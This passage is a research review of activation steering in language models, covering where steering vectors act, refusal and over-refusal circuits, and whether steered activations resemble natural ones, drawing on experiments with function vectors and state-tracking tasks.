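The last-layer vector can only make certain tokens more or less likely, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. In Qwen, it favoured the token "To" most, and raised its probability mainly at the start of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the unsteered model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so most of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from the choice of first word. In Llama, the vector favoured "Step" as the opening, and its gain was much smaller.

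Only one block follows the point where the penultimate-layer vector is added. Sinii and colleagues added this vector at different points in that block to find which parts contribute to its effect. In Qwen, adding it after the whole block made it about as effective as the last-layer vector. Adding it between attention and the MLP preserved over half of its gain, so much of the benefit came through the MLP. Also supplying it to one particular head's values closed the remaining gap, whereas supplying it to any one head's queries or keys had little effect. A vector trained for the point between attention and the MLP did at least as well as the original, so passing through this block's attention wasn't necessary.

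In Llama, skipping attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. So steering works largely without redirecting attention in both models, as in the refusal results, though here the evidence covers only the last block.

Sinii and colleagues tested whether an early vector turns into a later one as it passes through the model. They measured the shift that each vector caused at every later layer and compared it with the vector trained for that layer. For the layer-10 vector in Qwen, the cosine similarity was 0.51 one layer later but only 0.12 by layer 18. At the final layer, the average shifts from all the earlier vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector. The earlier vectors therefore seem to affect the intermediate layers differently but produce a similar result at the end, while the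 last-layer vector just changes the choice of words.

Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors orthogonal to the originals at layers 14 and 15, and accuracy fell with each new vector. By contrast, Cai and colleagues' eighth orthogonal set still worked well, but they steered many layers at once, which gives training more ways to make up for losing one direction.

The last experiment moved sets of vectors, one for each layer, between related models. Each transfer was scored on a scale where 0 is the receiving model's performance without vectors and 1 is its performance with its own vectors. Most transfers brought some gain. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.94 in the instruction-tuned version. The lowest score was −0.34, for vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This was a drop of only one percentage point, since the receiving model's own vectors added just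 three.

Some of the gains depended on the prompt format. Vectors from Llama's base model scored 0.74 in the instruction-tuned model when the prompt used the base model's format. In that format, the unsteered model's accuracy was only 3.3%. With the format from the main experiments, the unsteered model reached 11.8% and the transferred vectors brought no gain. The vectors may mostly have helped the model handle an unfamiliar format.

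### Steering that acts on attention, or mostly on MLPs

How a vector works also depends on where the researcher adds it. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied vectors added to the queries of attention heads. These vectors can act only by changing which tokens the heads attend to. Removing the parts of the vectors that most affected attention weights largely eliminated the steering effect. The change in attention also harmed the model's performance, because it drew weight away from the few tokens that the model relied on for reasoning and retrieval. A vector added to the residual stream has other ways to work, because it changes keys, values and MLP inputs as well as queries.

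Not all behaviours rely on attention values as refusal does. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Replacing the output of the layer-45 MLP with its unsteered average lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any MLP. That MLP was also the only component whose steered output noticeably raised detection when inserted into an unsteered run. Removing whole attention layers had little effect.

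Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their findings may be unique to refusal. They also tested only one steering layer per model and did not examine the MLPs closely, although about half of the strongest connections lead to them.

### The vector's route and the model's own

Patching a steered run shows how an added signal reaches the output. In an unsteered run, the model has to produce that signal itself, and it may use other components to do so.

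Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) studied refusal without steering in *From Detection to Refusal* and found that it begins with detecting the harmful part of a request. They compared pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and looked for attention heads that attend more to the harmful word. These "detection heads" are mostly in early and middle layers. The later heads that write the refusal depend on them, partly through MLP neurons.

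This account depends on where heads attend, yet Cheng and colleagues found that steering hardly needs to change that. The two results are compatible because a steering vector supplies a refusal signal at every token, so no head has to attend to the harmful word first. An experimenter who studied only steered runs could therefore miss the detection stage.

The two routes probably share some later components. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used activation patching on unsteered runs to choose attention heads, steering those heads worked better than steering random ones. To measure the overlap for refusal, researchers could find one circuit by patching between harmful and harmless requests and another by patching between steered and unsteered runs, then test how much of each effect the other circuit accounts for.

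The route the model uses without steering may also be hard to identify. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes an attempt to reverse mistaken refusals of harmless requests by patching in one head's output from a request the model had answered. Even the most effective heads changed the decision in only 3 of 49 cases, which suggests that the decision depends on many components.

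Training can also change which parts of the model produce refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse. After ordinary fine-tuning, an attention head had the largest effect on refusal. After fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, an MLP in the last layer had the largest effect, and after preference training the effect was spread over many MLPs. Gemma-2-9B showed a different pattern. A circuit found in one model may therefore not exist in another, even if both refuse the same requests.

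When steering vectors are trained at every layer to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes, the vector at one layer need not resemble what the prompt changes there, because it can compensate for what the vectors before it did. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that different methods of training these vectors gave very different vectors, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those of the prompted model. To learn what a prompt does at a given layer, the paper recommends replacing that layer's change with a vector while the prompt continues to act on all other layers.

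## Does steering put the model into a state it would reach by itself?

When a steering vector makes a model refuse, it adds a signal that the model normally computes from the request. The steered model might still reach a state that some ordinary prompt would produce. If it does, experiments on it are evidence about how the model normally works; otherwise, they may only show how the model reacts to activations it would never have without steering.

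Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely equals no natural activation, meaning one that a prompt produces. Prompts form a countable set, so their activations are only countably many points in a continuous space, and a shift from one of these points almost never lands exactly on another. However, this result also holds for shifts too small to affect anything, and it doesn't establish how close the nearest natural activation is. A more useful test is whether later layers process the steered activation as they would a natural one.

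Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguish changing an answer from changing a value that later steps use. Suppose a model adds 3 and 4 and then doubles the result, and an edit changes its answer from 14 to 16. The edit may have changed the sum from 7 to 8, or it may just have made "16" more likely. To find out, we can tell the model to triple the sum instead. If the edit changed the sum, the answer is now 24, but if it only favours "16", the answer may still be 16. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, likewise point out that two internal states can give the same answer now and different answers to later questions.

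### An edit that later steps compute with

Shih and colleagues built a task in which a fixed rule determines every step. The model reads a series of moves and writes down which of eight states it is in after each one. In one version, Q8, the states are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and each move multiplies the state by ±i or ±j. The order of the moves doesn't affect which of 1, i, j and k results, but it does affect the sign, since i·j = k and j·i = −k. The sign is the "hidden bit", which the model can only get right by tracking the sequence. The other version, D8, uses the eight symmetries of a square, and its hidden bit distinguishes symmetries that differ by a half-turn.

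They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out these states. They then edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the hidden bit appears in the text. The edit added the average difference between the activations for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. They left the text unchanged, so it gave one value of the bit while the edited activation represented the other.

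After the edit, the model's next hidden bit matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% of the time in D8. With edits in 16 random dimensions, or in dimensions orthogonal to the original 16, it matched about 2% of the time.

This result alone doesn't show that the model computed with the edited value. Reversing the current hidden bit always reverses the next one, because m·(−s) = −(m·s), so an edit that only pushed the model towards the opposite answer would also score well. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state and swapped the next move for one that requires the other answer. A fixed push towards one answer would fail on one of the two moves. The model gave the answer required by the move it received more often than the answer required by the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. With two possible answers,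 this means it gave the required answer about 79% of the time in Q8 and 84% in D8.

In another control, they copied in an activation from a real run that had the opposite hidden bit but continued with a different move. The model could either apply the current move or repeat what had happened in the other run. It applied the current move 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8.

The effect depends on how the model was trained. The same edit left the next bit at chance level in the original model and in one trained to write only the final state. Mistral-7B, trained to write every state, reached 93% and 94% agreement. The effect was weaker in Q8 when Qwen had to generate the running states itself. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, one-step agreement was 66% in Q8 and 90% in D8.

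The edited activation probably resembles one the model would have if the other value appeared in the text. The model learned in training to read its state from this token, and the edit changes what it reads there. So the experiment shows that an edit can change a value the model uses in later steps, but it is weak evidence that models keep such convenient values without being trained to write them down.

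### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a steering method that gets a model to perform a task without useful examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built them from prompts containing ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. The method has three steps:

1. Average each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts.
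2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat for every head.
3. Choose the heads with the largest effects over many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task of interest.

Patching thus selects the heads, and their outputs become the steering vector. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only words that the model got right with ten correct examples:

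| | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also found that function vectors restored performance on shuffled prompts in most of the models tested.

Shih and colleagues first built a similar function vector for the Q8 task. It produced the intended next bit 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the direct edit. Only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions of the direct edit, so they conclude that the function vector does not directly write to the same place.

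Their measurements still allow for a substantial overlap, however. A random vector would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in those dimensions. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.254. The function vector therefore contained the direct edit at roughly half strength (2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56), along with much else. Steering with that component removed would show whether it was responsible for the success.

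### Copying the natural activation

The main comparison used two word tasks: forming the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 64 test prompts per model had a correct version and a shuffled version with the same words. The natural change is the difference between the two versions' activations at the last token.

If a function vector works by recreating the model's natural state at the layer where it is added, then copying the activation from the correct prompt at that layer should also work, and the function vector should still work when shortened to the length of the natural change. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions after block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama.

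They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, as a share of a reference effect. The reference copies the correct prompt's activation at this layer and at every later one:

| Edit at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy natural activation at all remaining layers (reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Copy natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
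| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shortened to natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Neither prediction held, so Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the model's natural activation at the layer where the vector is added.

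The reference effect is useful for comparison but provides little evidence about how the model works. It comes from overwriting the last token's activation even after the final layer, so the unembedding receives exactly the vector it would receive on the correct prompt. The probabilities for the first token of the answer therefore have to match those of the correct prompt. The reference effect measures the gap between the two prompts, regardless of where the model stores information about the task.

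The results with shortened vectors are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a vector's effect were proportional to its length, making Qwen's vector 77 times shorter would reduce its effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is the measured value. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.032, within the 95% interval around the measured 0.017. There may therefore be no threshold below which the vectors stop working. The small size of the natural change still needs an explanation.

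One likely reason is that information about the task has not reached the last token by blocks 7 and 8. The heads that supply Qwen's function vector are in layers 16 to 18, and the one head that supplies Llama's is in layer 13, so an activation copied from block 7 or 8 does not include their output. When these heads run later, they read from earlier tokens, which still belong to the shuffled prompt.

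An activation the model produces by itself can be enough to steer it, if the activation comes from a suitable layer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied a single activation from the end of a prompt with examples into a run whose prompt had only the new word. They tried every layer, and one near the middle worked best. The model then reached 80% to 90% of the accuracy it had with examples, compared with an accuracy of 10% to 20% when it had neither the examples nor the copied activation. In three tests where the second prompt contained examples of a different task, the model still performed the task from the copied activation 77% to 95% of the time.

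Some tasks may need information from several positions. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) confirmed that copying the last token's activation worked for a task requiring factual knowledge, but found it did not work well for sorting items into categories.

The one-layer failure in Qwen and Llama therefore shows that the function vector doesn't restore what the model normally has at the last token after block 7 or 8. The steered model could still resemble an ordinary run at a later layer. Repeating the comparison just after the source heads would test this. The vectors would probably still be unusually large, because Shih and colleagues multiplied the average output of the source heads by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. They may have needed such high strengths because they used only three heads in Qwen and one in Llama.

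Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. Their results show that an effective steering vector can be very different from the natural change, but not how often this happens.

### What the large vectors do

An edit this large might change the answer whatever its direction. Shih and colleagues therefore tried other directions at the same length as the function vector:

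| Direction | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the right function vector clearly worked. In Qwen, the vector for another task did at least as well as the right one. The scoring may partly explain this, because the wrong answer came from the same set as the correct one. For "walk", the two candidates might be "walked" and "sang". A vector could favour "walked" by making the model pay more attention to the word "walk" than to the misleading examples, without containing any information about the past tense. The task, layer and strength also differed between Qwen and Llama, and any of these may have contributed to the different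 results.

Shih and colleagues tested whether the model turns the vector into a lasting representation of the task by adding the vector at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. Any changes made by the layers in between would remain. They tested seven effective vectors per model, covering four tasks, and the task-specific effect always disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the model. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted it from blocks 22–24 onwards in Qwen, which has 28 blocks, and from blocks 18–25 onwards in Llama, which has 32.

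They therefore found no evidence that the model quickly converts the vector into a self-sustaining state. The vector may simply stay in the residual stream until it reaches the later layers that use it. This fits the location of the source heads, since in an ordinary run only the layers after those heads can use their output. If so, steering supplies an exaggerated version of a natural signal earlier than an ordinary run would.

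A further experiment tested whether the vectors carry a general signal for "the correct answer". The prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and Shih and colleagues measured how steering changed the preference for label 0 over label 1. A signal for the correct answer would raise this preference when label 0 was right and lower it when label 1 was right. Their averages imply the following changes:

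| | Label 0 is right | Label 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −1.41 | −0.78 |
| Llama | −0.03 | 0.48 |

Steering Qwen favoured label 1 in both cases. Steering Llama had almost no effect in one case and favoured the wrong label in the other. Without steering, the models followed the assignment 93% and 70% of the time. The vectors therefore do not simply promote whichever answer is correct. But this is only weak evidence that they don't represent a task, because there is no obvious reason why a vector for translating into Spanish would help a model choose between arbitrary labels.

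Mean-difference vectors can also become tied to particular labels. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built such vectors from questions about whether behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C), then reassigned the letters. If "expected" moves from C to A, a vector that represents the judgement should now favour A, but one tied to the letter should still favour C. Averaged over four models, the vectors followed the old letters more than the judgements in all five reassignments. The effect almost vanished when they built the vectors from activations before the answer options appeared. Vectors for a different set of moral judgements followed the meaning rather than the letters.

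Gao and colleagues added those vectors about three quarters of the way through each model, at only 0.8 times the mean difference, so the edits were not oversized. An edit of natural size can therefore be effective at a suitable layer and still control something other than what the researcher intended.

### Natural size does not guarantee a natural route

Even a mean-difference vector of natural length can make a network use components that no ordinary input would activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with two possible activations for each of two classes. One unit in their small network computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and produces an output only if the result is positive:

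| | Activation | Value at the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Class A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |

The unit is therefore inactive on every natural input. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5. The network now outputs class A, as intended, but only because of a unit that contributes nothing when the network classifies class A inputs without steering.

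Grant and colleagues found that several common edits, including mean-difference edits and a form of patching that replaces part of an activation, produced activations outside the natural distribution. They consider a change harmless for most purposes if later layers don't use it. Whether any other change matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

### Can scalars keep the activation natural?

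An activation scalar can't add a new direction to the activation it multiplies, but it can still put the model into a state it wouldn't reach by itself. In the example above, no positive factor can activate the silent unit, because its value is never above zero. But multiplying by −1 changes the values for class B from −1 and −2 to 1 and 2, which can activate the unit just as the steering vector does. Positive factors can also activate a unit that would otherwise stay silent. If a unit responds only to values above 0.5, a factor of 1.5 raises a value of 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough.

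A scalar usually can't turn one natural activation into another, because it can do so only if both lie on the same line through the origin. Suppose that a component writes (3, 1) when a hidden bit is 1 and (3, −1) when it is 0. No factor turns one of these into the other, and multiplying (3, 1) by −1 gives (−3, −1), which the component may never write by itself. If the component instead writes (0, 1) and (0, −1), a factor of −1 swaps them exactly.

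The natural variation in an activation's length gives some idea of how much a scalar can change that length before it leaves the usual range. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the length of the residual stream at the last token for 5,918 pairs of questions and answers. From the fourth layer onwards, the standard deviation was 2% to 8% of the average length in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2% to 3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying a residual stream of average length by 1.2 would therefore put it at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average in Llama and about 6 in Qwen. Aparin and Gaintseva found much more variation in Gemma, so a scalar that is extreme in one model may be ordinary in another.

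For the residual stream, an unusual length may matter less than an unusual direction. Aparin and Gaintseva trained classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. The classifiers did about as well without length information as with it, and those given only the length were close to chance. Layer normalisation also removes changes in the stream's length from the next block's input, but scaling individual attention or MLP outputs can still change the stream's direction.

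Another difficulty is that some natural activations lie along curves. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along such a curve gave outputs close to those of the unedited model, while steering in a straight line gave outputs far from them. Scaling also moves an activation in a straight line, towards or away from the origin.

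No published study appears to have tested whether learned scalars keep a model's activations within their natural range. Stoehr and colleagues showed that scalars could flip answers, but this doesn't show that the activations stayed in that range. Researchers could test this directly by recording the range of each activation over many ordinary prompts, limiting the scalars so that activations stay within it, and checking whether the answer still flips. They could also train scalars to reverse the hidden bit in the state-tracking model and then change the next move. If the model applied each new move to the reversed state, the scalars would have changed a value the model uses in its computation.
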